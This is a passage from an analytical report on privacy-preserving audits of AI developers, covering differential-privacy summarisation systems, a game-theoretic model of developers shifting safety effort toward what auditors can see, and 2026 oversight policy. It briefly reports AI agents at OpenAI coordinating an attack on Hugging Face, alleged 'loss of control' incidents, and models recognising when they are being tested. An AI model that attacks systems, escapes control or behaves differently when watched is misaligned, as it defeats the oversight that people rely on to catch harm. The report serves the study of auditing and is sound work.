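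The privacy guarantee reduced the number of topics Urania's summaries covered. Liu and colleagues measured how many topics from a non-private system's summaries also appeared in Urania's. The score was 0.907 without noise, 0.723 in the least private setting and 0.078 in the most private, while the number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300. Even the most private setting had a total privacy budget of about 5 across all steps, which in the worst case barely protects a single conversation. Yet an AI judge preferred Urania's summaries to the non-private ones 62% to 70% of the time. An auditor could easily read a well-written report without noticing that most topics were missing.

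Google has since used Urania on real requests for AI-generated images, because its researchers could not look at users' images directly. Differential privacy only limits how much one conversation can change the odds of a disclosure, so *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) overstates the guarantee by calling it "impossible" for the model to reveal sensitive data.

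Newer systems lose less information. In *CALLIOPE* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposes topics from a list of common keywords. A tighter privacy budget shortens the list and makes the topics broader, whereas in Urania it makes the groups more random. If no keyword is common enough, the model proposes topics from its general knowledge, and the topic list then contains no evidence about the developer.

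These systems are designed to hide rare topics. *SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) releases a category found in the data only if its noisy count passes a threshold, set so that a category with one record passes with probability δ. If the noise has a standard deviation of 10 and δ is one in a million, the threshold is about 49 records. A new kind of misuse that appears in 20 conversations would almost certainly stay hidden. SHIP partly compensates by having a model suggest other categories that the data might contain. It then releases a synthetic table designed to preserve how often categories occur together, so analysts can ask new questions without using more of the privacy budget.

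Chen and colleagues tested how many factual questions an AI agent could answer correctly from each system's output alone. Each answer was a number, a comparison, or a yes or no. Flat-Open and Flat-Close are simpler systems that sort conversations into a single level of categories. The figures are for WildChat, a public collection of real conversations.

| System | ε = 1 | ε = 5 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
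| Urania | 6.0% | 7.3% | 7.0% |
| Flat-Close | 35.0% | 38.7% | 38.7% |
| Flat-Open | 45.3% | 46.3% | 45.3% |
| SHIP | 63.0% | 53.3% | 58.7% |

SHIP, which was built for this task, did best but still got 37% to 47% of the answers wrong. A larger privacy budget didn't help, which suggests that most of the errors come from how the models sort conversations rather than from the noise. Chen and colleagues warn that their answer key uses the same three-level structure as SHIP, which may favour it. SHIP failed to recover long sequences of topics within a conversation, so it would be a poor tool for checking whether a chatbot gradually led users towards something harmful.

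Razeghi's system suits repeated audits better than Urania because it measures concepts that the parties fix in advance, so a regulator can compare results directly from year to year. Urania forms new groups for each dataset, so this year's "medical advice" group may not match last year's. A program also checks that the written summary agrees with the released numbers, though it can't check whether those numbers are complete. None of these systems has been tested with planted violations, so it is unknown how well they distinguish violations from noise.

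### Checking whether a model was trained privately

"Auditing" can also refer to a different task, testing a developer's claim that it trained a model with differential privacy, so that the model reveals little about any person in its training data. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025) describes how a tester can check such a claim by comparing how often certain outputs occur with and without a chosen record. The comparison gives a lower bound on the true ε.

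The limit on separation also sets a minimum for ε. If a test tells the two cases apart with separation s, then ε must be at least ln((1 + s)/(1 − s)). Suppose a developer claims ε = 1 but a test reaches a separation of 0.8. If the tester ran enough trials to rule out luck, the true ε is at least about 2.2 and the claim is false. A test that doesn't contradict the claim is only weak evidence for it, because a better test might contradict it.

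Private training protects the people in the training data, but not those whose records an auditor uses. It also makes the audit somewhat harder. When Zaccour and colleagues audited privately trained models, their estimates varied more for the same number of people, and their errors were larger when variables were missing.

### Exempting suspected targets

*Privacy for the Protected (Only)* (Kearns, Roth and colleagues, 2015) describes a way to find rare cases. It divides a population into targets, such as terrorists or people with an infectious disease, and everyone else. Only non-targets are guaranteed differential privacy. Investigators don't know at first who the targets are, but they can find out whether a person is one by examining them, which takes significant resources.

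The method searches a network of contacts. Investigators start with a known target and examine that person's contacts, then the contacts of each new target, until they find no more targets. To find a separate group, they score everyone else by closeness to the known targets, add noise to the scores and examine people in the noisy order. If they find k separate groups, the search has a total privacy budget of (k − 1)ε. This total depends on the number of groups, not the number of targets, so finding a group of 700 uses no more of the budget than finding a group of two.

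Kearns and colleagues tested this on networks of 235,710 film actors and 956,043 scientists, with simulated targets and ε = 0.05 for each new group. When most targets belonged to one large group, the private search found almost as many as a search without noise, and it raised the probability of any outcome for a protected person by at most about 17%. When there were several medium-sized groups, the gap between the two searches was wider. When the targets were scattered in small groups, both searches found few. The exemption therefore helps least with isolated incidents, which noisy counts also miss.

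An AI audit could use the method to trace accounts that coordinate cyberattacks through a chatbot. The method is less suitable when the developer is responsible for the violation. If a chatbot encouraged a user to harm herself, the proof is in her own record, and exempting that record from the privacy protection would expose her. It would be better to ask for her consent. Internal agent transcripts and incident reports are easier to exempt because they mostly concern the company.

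The exemption also relies on trusting the investigators, who see the whole network, including protected people's contacts. The guarantee covers only what others can infer from the list of targets and what happens to them. It doesn't hide whether someone is a target, and the model assumes that examinations are never wrong.

Kearns and colleagues note that investigators could avoid using private contacts by examining everyone, but reject this as too expensive and too intrusive. An AI reader in an enclave would do it cheaply, but it would make mistakes. A reader that wrongly flags 5% of harmless conversations would expose about 500 of them in a log of 10,000 while looking for a single grave incident. If a human reviewer checked the flags in a clean room first, most of those conversations would never reach the regulator, but the reviewer would still have read them.

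## How a developer responds when some harms are measured less precisely

Noise hides some violations better than others, and a developer can often work out which. An auditor who has to divide one privacy budget among several statistics may measure discrimination precisely and self-harm failures only roughly. A developer that knows this has a reason to focus its safety work on discrimination.

Companies seem to improve what auditors measure. After public audits of how well face-analysis software guessed people's gender, Amazon and Microsoft released updated versions. *Saving Face* (2020) found that the updated versions' error rates differed little between groups on that task but a great deal on other tasks. This doesn't show that either company took effort away from the other tasks, and the case didn't involve privacy noise.

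*Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models what happens when the auditor checks every harm but measures some more precisely than others.

### What the developer and the auditor each want

The auditor moves first and announces how it will divide its checks and its privacy budget. For each harm j, the model uses these quantities:

- **π_j** is the share of the auditor's checks that go to the harm. The shares add up to 1.
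- **ε_j** is the harm's part of the privacy budget, which has a fixed total.
- **α_j(ε_j)** is detectability, which rises from 0 with no budget towards 1 with an unlimited one.
- **h_j** is the harm if the developer does nothing, **m_j** is the developer's effort to reduce it, and **g_j(h_j, m_j)** is the harm that remains.
- **c_j(m_j)** is the cost of that effort.
- **w_j** is how much the harm matters to society.

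Detectability is closely related to separation. For the common types of noise in the paper's appendix, detectability equals (d − f)/(1 − f), where d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. The deeper audit from the earlier example, with d = 0.55 and f = 0.10, would have a detectability of 0.5.

The developer sees the announcement and chooses its efforts to

minimise Σ π_j α_j(ε_j) g_j(h_j, m_j) + Σ c_j(m_j), subject to Σ c_j(m_j) ≤ B

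The first sum is the harm the developer expects the auditor to detect, which represents fines and other consequences. The second is what the developer spends, up to a limit B. The weights w_j don't appear because this developer cares only about what the auditor detects.

If the developer puts some effort into every harm, its best choice satisfies

π_j α_j(ε_j) |∂g_j/∂m_j| = (1 + λ) c_j′(m_j)

The left side is how much detected harm a little more effort would prevent, and the right side is what that effort would cost. The term λ is zero unless the spending limit binds. When the auditor sees a harm more clearly, the left side grows, and the developer puts more effort into preventing that harm until rising costs and diminishing returns make the two sides equal again. The developer therefore puts less effort into preventing the less visible of two otherwise identical harms.

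The auditor anticipates this response, written m_j*, and divides its checks and budget to minimise the observability gap, the weighted harm that it fails to detect:

gap = Σ w_j (1 − π_j α_j(ε_j)) g_j(h_j, m_j*)

This sum excludes detected harm, even though people have suffered it. An auditor can therefore shrink the gap just by detecting more of the harm, even if no one becomes safer.

### Three harms, one of which matters most

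The paper's worked example has three harms that all start at 1. The first has a weight of 3, and the other two each have a weight of 1. Effort m reduces a harm to e^(−m) and costs m²/2, and the developer may spend up to 1.5. Detectability is 1 − e^(−ε), and the total privacy budget is 3.

The table compares equal treatment of the three harms with an allocation that favours the first. The middle column shows the new allocation with the developer's effort unchanged.

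| | Equal allocation | Weighted allocation, effort unchanged | Weighted allocation, developer responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of checks | ⅓ each | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 |
| Privacy budget | 1 each | 2.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 2.4, 0.3, 0.3 |
| Share of harm detected (π × α) | 0.21 each | 0.55, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.55, 0.05, 0.05 |
| Harm that remains | 0.838 each | 0.838 each | 0.687, 0.952, 0.952 |
| Observability gap | 3.308 | 2.732 | 2.742 |
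| True weighted harm | 4.191 | 4.191 | 3.966 |

Burnat and Davidson report that the weighted allocation cuts the gap by about 17%, from 3.308 to 2.742. The middle column shows that the gap would have fallen to 2.732 if the developer had not changed its conduct. The developer's response raises it by 0.010, so none of the reduction comes from better conduct. The developer reduces the first harm, about half of which the auditor would have caught anyway, and allows more of the other two, 95% of which the auditor misses.

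The developer's response helps the public, but by less than one would expect from the 17%. True weighted harm falls by 5%, from 4.191 to 3.966, while unweighted total harm rises by 3%, from 2.51 to 2.59. The benefit therefore depends on whether the first harm really matters three times as much as each of the others.

Following the objective literally would also lead to an allocation that few regulators would accept. If the auditor devotes every check and the whole privacy budget to the first harm, the gap falls to 2.09 and true weighted harm to 3.73, both better than under the paper's weighted allocation, but the developer does nothing about the other two harms. A regulator with a legal duty to watch all three would have to set a minimum level of precision for each.

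All of these changes are small compared with the effect of a larger penalty, so careful allocation matters most when the law caps the penalty. Under equal allocation, the developer spends only 0.047 of the 1.5 it could spend, because it expects the auditor to detect only 21% of the harm and the penalty is just one unit per unit detected. If the penalty were ten times as large, the developer would spend 1.15 and true weighted harm would fall by half, to 2.08.

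### When does the response make things worse?

The paper's main theorem compares this developer with one that ignores what the auditor can see. The second developer spends its whole limit according to some other plan, such as effort in proportion to each harm's size. The theorem states that the responding developer leaves a strictly larger observability gap if the auditor divides its checks and privacy budget equally or in proportion to harm, and if:

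- every harm starts above zero and has a positive weight;
- the auditor sees at least two harms with different clarity;
- the ranking of harms by importance differs from their ranking by visibility;
- the developer puts some effort into every harm;
- after the developer's response, the more visible harms are the smaller ones.

The theorem also assumes that effort has diminishing returns and rising costs. When harms differ in size or in how easily noise hides them, about half of all pairs break the last condition on the list under equal or harm-proportional auditing. The theorem's conclusion still held in all 1,600 simulated cases that Burnat and Davidson checked.

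Those cases are weaker support than they seem, because the two developers spend very different amounts. In the three-harm example under equal allocation, every harm is equally visible, so the developer gains nothing by shifting effort between them. Yet the responding developer leaves a gap of 3.31, while one that spent the full 1.5 evenly would leave 1.45. The simulations have the same problem, because under their stated settings the responding developer would spend less than a tenth of even the smallest limit. The comparison therefore mostly reflects how little that developer spends, rather than which harms it spends on.

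When the spending limit binds, both developers spend the same amount and differ only in how they divide their effort among the harms. The theorem, as stated in the paper's May 2026 version, can then fail. In one counterexample, three harms start at 1 and have weights of 10, 1 and 2, and equal allocation lets the auditor detect 30%, 20% and 10% of them. With the same cost and harm formulas as before and a spending limit of 0.015, all the theorem's conditions hold, since the third harm matters more than the second but is less visible. Yet the responding developer leaves a gap of 8.55, smaller than the 8.69 left by a developer that spreads its effort evenly.

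The proof relies on there being a pair of harms in which the more visible one is less important. One such pair isn't enough to show that shifting effort does damage, because the developer also moves effort towards the first harm, which is both the most visible and by far the most important. A safer conclusion is that the shift does damage when, on balance, it takes effort away from the most important harms.

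### Why not audit each harm in proportion to its size?

The paper argues that dividing checks and privacy budget in proportion to each harm's size is generally not the best choice. At the best allocation, a little more privacy budget would bring the same benefit whichever harm the auditor used it on. That benefit depends on the harm's weight, how often the auditor checks it, how fast its detectability rises with more budget, and how strongly the developer would respond.

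The counterexample has two harms of equal size and weight. Detectability is 1 − e^(−2ε) for the first and 1 − e^(−ε) for the second, so the same budget makes the first easier to detect. Proportional auditing gives each a budget of 1. Burnat and Davidson's formulas imply that the auditor should move budget to the second harm, although they write that it should go to the first. At equal budgets, detectability is 86% for the first harm and 63% for the second, so extra budget does more good for the second, where more is left to detect. With checks split evenly, the best budgets are about 0.87 for the first and 1.13 for the second.

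Proportional auditing is therefore still not optimal, but the loss is only about half a percent, with the gap falling from 0.948 to 0.943. A regulator could reasonably prefer the simpler rule in a case like this.

### What the simulations found

Burnat and Davidson propose an algorithm called Strategic Private Audit Design (SPAD) to find better allocations. It tries an allocation, calculates the developer's best response, adjusts the allocation to shrink the gap, and repeats. They tested it with 5 or 10 harms and 50 random set-ups for each combination of settings. The table shows how much smaller the gap was with SPAD when the total privacy budget was between 0.5 and 5.

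| SPAD compared with | All harms equally important | Harms of unequal importance |
|---|---|---|
| Equal allocation | 5–14% | 20–44% |
| Allocation in proportion to harm | 5–12% | 20–41% |
| Allocation in proportion to importance | Same as equal allocation | 13–20% |

The 13–20% figure is the best measure of what the algorithm adds, because an auditor can favour important harms without predicting the developer's response. With a total budget of 0.1, however it is divided, the auditor learns so little that the developer has hardly any reason to reduce any harm.

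These reductions are in the observability gap, which fell by 17% in the three-harm example while true weighted harm fell by 5%. The harms are also invented, and the main results assume a developer that knows the allocation and responds optimally. SPAD kept a smaller advantage against a less capable simulated developer, which stopped searching after 50 steps. Burnat and Davidson leave open whether real developers behave this way. A regulator would also need to know the developer's costs and spending limit, which the developer has an incentive to misstate.

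The model also assumes that detectability depends only on the privacy budget, although a larger harm is easier to detect through the same noise, as in the chatbot example. A developer that neglects a poorly measured harm therefore risks letting it grow until the auditor notices. The model omits this risk, which would discourage such neglect. In the simulations, the remaining harm often differed greatly from the level Burnat and Davidson used to fix detectability.

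### Keeping the developer away from the noise

In the model, the developer can change only its safety effort, not the mechanism that adds the noise. If it could change that mechanism, it wouldn't need to reduce even the visible harms, because it could distort their statistics and attribute the distortion to the noise.

*Verifiable Differential Privacy* (Biswas and Cormode, 2022) proposes that whoever publishes a noisy count also prove that the noise was drawn honestly. The noise is the total of many coin flips. The publisher commits to its secret flips before public flips determine which of them are reversed, so it can't steer the total. A zero-knowledge proof confirms the calculation without revealing the secret flips.

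The proof can make a count much less precise. By the paper's formula, a count with ε = 0.1 and δ of one in a million needs about 145,000 flips. The resulting noise has a standard deviation of about 190, compared with 14 in the chatbot example. Separation for 100 extra failures would drop from 0.99 to about 0.21. The formula is probably conservative, but an auditor would have to check this before relying on it.

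An attested enclave also meets the assumption, since outsiders can confirm which code generates the noise. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) uses one for private training. The enclave generates the noise itself and rechecks random parts of the work it hands to a faster, untrusted chip. In the Google system that Cheu and colleagues describe, attestation covers ε, δ, the noise algorithm and how many times each upload may be used.

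But that system doesn't fix the cap on each upload's contribution or the processing that comes before the count, because the privacy guarantee holds whatever they are. An audit also needs the count to be accurate. Suppose a language model first sorts conversations into harmful and harmless. If the developer is allowed to write the model's instructions, it can make the model miss a harm, and the enclave will then add the correct noise to a count that is too low. Both sides would have to approve those instructions as well as the noise.

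A developer may also be able to make a measurement less precise by supplying less evidence. *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates a company that overstates a safety measure by 5 percentage points. With 1,000 records, the margin of error is about 3 points and the auditor catches the overstatement. With 100 records, the margin is almost 10 points and the company passes every time. Requiring at least 500 records catches the company at its first audit, but would also flag an honest report about a small group.

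### Equal precision, secrecy and rotation

The only remedy the paper analyses is how to divide precision among the harms. It notes that shifting stops when the auditor detects the same share of every harm. This requires unequal privacy budgets, because some harms need more budget than others to be equally detectable. In the two-harm counterexample, the budgets would be 0.67 and 1.33, and the gap would rise slightly, to 0.956. Equal precision also can't steer effort towards the harms that matter most, which the weighted allocation did in the three-harm example. It seems best suited to cases where people can't agree on the weights.

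The paper doesn't analyse keeping the allocation secret, but its model suggests that secrecy could backfire. If the auditor adopted the weighted allocation while the developer still expected equal treatment, the gap would be small but true weighted harm would stay at 4.191 (the middle column of the three-harm table). The 5% improvement happens only because the developer knows what the auditor will look for.

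Secrecy is more useful against behaviour that a developer can switch on and off. In Burnat and Davidson's benchmark, a company files 12 reports and the auditor checks four. A company that knows which four can report honestly in those and overstate the rest without being caught. When the auditor picked at random and kept the choice private, it caught the company in all 30 simulated runs, even when the company guessed which reports would be checked and was honest in those. The company couldn't change its plan during a run, so this result doesn't rule out cleverer evasion.

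Rotation means measuring a different harm precisely each year. The paper doesn't apply the model to rotation, but doing so suggests that it could work very well or very badly. Suppose the auditor devotes all its checks and privacy budget to one of the three harms each year. If it picks the harm at random and the developer has to act before finding out which one, detection averages 32% for each harm, compared with 21% under equal allocation. True weighted harm then falls to 3.90, lower than under the announced weighted allocation. If the developer knows the order and can move its effort every year, it neglects the two harms the auditor isn't checking, and average true weighted harm rises to 4.30, worse than under equal allocation.

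Rotation is therefore safer for harms that take a long time to fix, such as those that require retraining a model. A filter that the developer can turn on for a year and then turn off gives little protection if the auditor's schedule is predictable.

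## When a more private audit changes what a developer does

A developer that knows exactly what an auditor will measure can still ignore the audit if nothing happens when it fails. The claim that private audits change conduct depends on every step of a longer argument:

1. Developers refuse deeper audits because those audits would expose confidential material.
2. A technique such as an enclave protects the material, so developers accept the audit.
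3. The deeper audit separates violators from compliant developers better than the audit it replaces.
4. Someone acts on the result.
5. Breaking the rule therefore pays less than before.

In the running example, a developer saves $10 million by skipping a safeguard and faces a fine of up to $50 million. The deeper audit, with separation of 0.45, raises a violator's expected fine by $22.5 million if the regulator fines every developer that fails. If the regulator acts on only 40% of failures, the increase is $9 million, which is less than the developer saves by skipping the safeguard. If nobody acts on failures, even an audit with separation of 1 does not deter violations.

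### Is confidentiality the real obstacle?

OpenAI's dealings with outside assessors in late 2026 partly test the first two premises. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced projects with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of on-site work on a handful of models and on OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour. Transluce states that this access is not comparable to an employee's, and OpenAI decides whether to grant any further request.

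Confidentiality explains some of the limits on assessors' access better than others. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, complained that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. An AI reader in an enclave might help by searching those messages and releasing only agreed answers. Private techniques would help less with interviews. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee whom the company hasn't approved in advance. Encryption can't replace that conversation, because employees are most useful when they mention something the assessor hadn't thought to ask about.

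Many evaluators are also short of time. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological abilities, agreed to five business days with OpenAI's Astra model and got four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. A voluntary standard for evaluators, AEF-1, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that evaluators accept such terms because the companies "have all the bargaining power". Using a secure enclave does not give evaluators more bargaining power.

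OpenAI gave NPR an innocent explanation for its caution, saying that embedded evaluations have no standards yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors may ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. The best test of such an explanation is to offer an audit that protects the secret the developer has cited, because a developer that still refuses must have another reason.

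### What a refusal reveals

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published an argument in 1981 for why silence can be revealing. Suppose ten developers have different safety scores, from 1 to 10. Each knows its own score and can either prove it at no cost or stay silent, but can't lie. If all ten stay silent, customers assume the average, 5.5, so developers with scores of 6 or more do better by proving them. Customers then assume that a silent developer has an average score of 3, so those with 4 and 5 do better by proving theirs too. For the same reason, the developer with a score of 3 proves it next, and then the one with 2. Only the developer with a score of 1 gains nothing by proving it, so customers can infer that a silent developer has the lowest score.

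The argument weakens quickly when proving a score has drawbacks for the developer. If those drawbacks are as bad as losing two points, developers with scores of 8, 9 and 10 prove theirs first, then 7, then 6. Customers then assume that a silent developer has a score of 3. The developer with a score of 5 would gain two points by proving it, which would only offset the drawbacks, so it has no reason to do so. Half the developers stay silent, and customers can't tell the middling ones from the worst. Risking a trade secret is one such drawback, so a technique that lowers the risk should make silence more suspicious.

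The same happens when an audit only separates violators from compliant developers. Suppose 20 of 100 developers break a rule. If the only available audit exposes trade secrets, 48 of the 80 compliant developers and 18 of the 20 violators might refuse it. Violators would then make up about 27% of refusals, not much more than their 20% share of all developers. If an audit that protects trade secrets becomes available, and the same 18 violators but only 4 compliant developers refuse it, violators make up 82% of refusals.

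However, suspicion has to cost the developer something. With a $50 million fine, a compliant developer that takes the deeper audit expects to lose $5 million to false alarms, and a violator expects to lose $27.5 million. If refusing costs $15 million in penalties or lost business, compliant developers take the audit and violators refuse it. Violators then lose $10 million more than compliant developers, which cancels what they saved by skipping the safeguard. The cost of refusing can therefore deter violations even if no violator ever takes the audit. If refusing costs less than $15 million, skipping the safeguard and refusing the audit is more profitable than complying.

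Some developers will have innocent reasons to refuse even a safe audit. A small company may lack the engineers to move its model into an enclave, and a contract with a military customer may forbid any outside access. Such a company would be penalized for refusing whether or not it followed the rule, so the penalty gives it no reason to follow the rule. The regulator could offer these developers a different audit, but violators would then claim the same difficulties.

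Outsiders must also know what the developer refused. A developer can accept a shallow audit, decline the revealing parts and advertise that it has passed. Transluce's agreement guards against this by letting it report what it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how that affected its conclusions. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that Apollo has a similar right. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. These clauses need no new technology and may deter as effectively as an enclave if customers or regulators respond to what the assessors report.

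### From access to evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make evaluators' results useful now that companies have promised them access. This challenges the third premise, that a deeper audit separates better. An auditor may read every log and still not know which entries matter, or test a model for weeks and learn only how it behaves during testing.

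Alex Mallen of the non-profit Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to generalize results much beyond the specific settings of a test. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that models are becoming so aware of their situation that evaluators are losing the ability to test them when the models believe nobody is watching. An enclave hides the test questions from the developer, but the model still reads them and may recognize that it is being tested.

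The best reply is that some evidence exists only inside the company. METR could not have learned from outside that OpenAI's agents had coordinated the attack on Hugging Face. Mallen also thinks evaluators now have fairly strong evidence that current AI systems don't cheat on tasks in pursuit of very long-term goals. So access can produce evidence, but the published enclave trials did not measure how much. A regulator could find out by planting violations in some models and records, leaving others clean, and measuring how often the auditor tells them apart. Until someone does this, the regulator has to guess how well any deeper audit it pays for can distinguish violations from compliance.

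### What follows a bad result

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes its commitments. Each company will monitor its models with internal controls, have an internal team check those controls, and work with an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls are effective. A committee of independent directors will receive the reports and ensure that the company fixes any problems.

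The accord therefore specifies where a bad audit result goes, but its commitments contain no penalty. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document sets up no common government-appointed auditor and no single way of testing, which leaves each company to choose its own auditor and methods. The signatories accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a new federal task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its announcement on 4 October. That puts the deadline around the start of February 2027.

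The embedded-evaluator pledges rely mainly on publicity. Transluce controls its report and will give an unredacted version to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. However, OpenAI may ask Transluce to redact intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A serious finding about such a model would reach the committee but not the public, and the published terms don't oblige OpenAI to stop using the model.

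Illinois is the first US state to require outside audits of large AI developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its audit duty covers frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Only the state's Attorney General can seek penalties, which are capped at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

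These caps are too low to deter a very profitable violation. In the running example, the first fine would offset only a tenth of the $10 million gain, even with a perfect audit. If the Attorney General could fine several breaches separately, cancelling the gain would take four maximum fines with a perfect audit and nine with the deeper audit.

The penalty for skipping the audit is also small. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* lists failure to obtain an audit as a breach that can lead to a fine. The first fine is at most $1 million, which is no more than Brundage and colleagues' estimate of the cost of a single moderate-assurance audit. A developer with something to hide might find it cheaper to skip the audit once, unless customers or investors punish it too.

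The list also includes a developer's failure to follow its own safety framework. Including this gives the auditor a definite standard to check, but it also rewards developers for making few and vague commitments, since these are easier to meet.

The EU AI Act allows much larger fines. As adopted in 2024, it lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so (Article 92), although NPR reports that the Act only recommends outside evaluators to large developers and does not require them. From August 2026, the Commission can fine a provider that refuses access for an evaluation up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101). The Act therefore sets a serious penalty for refusal, as the disclosure argument requires.

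The table shows the largest gain from a violation that fines alone could deter, assuming the authority imposes the maximum fine after every failed audit. The EU figures are for a developer with an annual turnover of $10 billion.

| | Outside audit | Maximum fine | Gain deterred at separation 0.45 | Gain deterred at separation 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Promised by six companies | None | $0 | $0 |
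| Embedded-evaluator pledges | Promised by Anthropic and OpenAI | None | $0 | $0 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Required yearly from 2028 | $1M, then $3M | $0.45M, then $1.35M | $1M, then $3M |
| EU AI Act | Recommended; the Commission may order its own | $300M | $135M | $300M |

A better audit can't substitute for a penalty. Raising separation from 0.45 to 1 adds nothing under the accord and at most $1.65 million under the Illinois law.

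Congress could still change the American rules. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would bar states from imposing new audit duties on AI developers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). On 19 November, one of its two sponsors proposed that stricter state laws should remain in force. As of 29 November, no federal statute overrode state AI laws. Illinois may accept compliance with designated federal audit rules in place of its own if the federal rules are at least substantially equivalent, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

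Developers can also lose money without breaching an audit law. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging a "loss of control" in 80 incidents, including the Hugging Face attack, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. That month, Anthropic registered to sell shares to the public, and CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations* reports that nearly a third of its filing dealt with the risks its models could pose. Courts and investors could use an auditor's findings, and the losses they can cause may be far larger than the fines in Illinois.

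But larger losses also make a voluntary audit less attractive. A developer that expects the results to be used in court has a new reason to refuse, and it can present that reason as a concern about confidentiality. The easiest voluntary audits to arrange are therefore likely to be those whose results would harm the developer least.

Publicity had some effect in 2026. OpenAI promised deeper access after details of the Hugging Face attack had become public and Anthropic had made a similar pledge. This shows that exposure can lead a company to make promises, but the attack itself, Anthropic's announcement and the outside investigation also gave OpenAI reason to make this one. The promise isn't evidence that the prospect of an audit stopped anyone from breaking a rule.

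### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor that depends on the developer may soften its findings to keep its client happy. If auditors ignore 60% of the failures they find, at violators and compliant developers alike, separation falls from 0.45 to 0.18. That is just below the 0.20 needed to deter the $10 million violation, even if the enclave and the cryptography work perfectly.

Several evaluators have disclosed ties to the companies they assess. METR takes no payment from AI companies beyond free use of their products, but it said in one report that this and its access to unreleased models "incentivize a cordial relationship", according to NPR. Some of its staff also have close personal relationships with people at those companies. Accenture, the consulting firm Anthropic chose as its first embedded evaluator, also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote its AI tools.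 Transluce takes no payment for its OpenAI pilot, though OpenAI pays for the computing and must approve the staff who take part. OpenAI has a legitimate reason to require approval, which lets it screen for security problems and conflicts of interest.

LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that proposed laws would make this dependence permanent. Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would have to hire licensed private organisations to audit how they manage risk. Supporters argue that these organisations understand the technology better than any agency and that competition will keep their standards high. LawAI objects that developers would typically choose and pay them, so the organisations would compete to please the companies they audit. It proposes mandatory liability insurance instead, because an insurer that misjudges a risk loses its own money.

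Insurance gives the insurer a financial interest in an accurate audit, but that interest depends on the insurer being able to pay claims. If a disaster would exceed its capital, the insurer has the same reason as the developer to neglect the worst outcomes. Insurers would also have little past data for pricing rare catastrophes. Alternatively, a regulator could assign auditors and pay them from a levy on developers, so that developers couldn't choose a lenient auditor.

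Even a government-paid auditor may have poor incentives. *Both eyes open* (Bova, 2024) models a market of 50 auditors and 50 AI companies. Auditors choose whether to invest in good methods, and companies see that choice before deciding how safely to work. Good methods cost an auditor one unit more than they earn from clients, and poor methods never catch an unsafe company. The government can't tell which auditors use good methods, so a flat subsidy goes to all of them and doesn't affect their choice.

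In the model, paying auditors for the violations they catch can fail. If companies behave well whenever they face a good auditor, that auditor catches nobody, earns no reward and loses its investment. Auditors then stop investing, and companies stop behaving well. Bova recommends "vigilant incentives", under which the government pays auditors unless it finds they missed a violation they should have caught.

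Suppose the government pays 5 units per audited company. A good auditor keeps 4 after its costs. A poor auditor, whose clients all cut corners, keeps all 5 unless the government discovers the violations it missed. If the government discovers 30% of missed violations, the poor auditor expects 3.5 and would earn more by investing in good audits. In this example, the scheme works only if the government discovers more than 20% of missed violations.

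If the enclave used for a private audit deletes everything except the verdict, nobody can later establish whether the auditor should have noticed a problem. According to McDermott, the Illinois law requires developers to keep an unredacted copy of each audit report for as long as they deploy the model and for five years afterward. A private audit could likewise leave an encrypted record that a court can open after an incident.

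Bova's results come from a theoretical model in which auditors never accuse a safe company and every company has to be audited. The incentives also helped less when the market had about 10 AI companies, which is closer to the number at the frontier, than when it had 50.

### The dispute over OpenAI's dismissed researchers

Auditors also depend on employees who can explain what the records mean. In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's own investigation.

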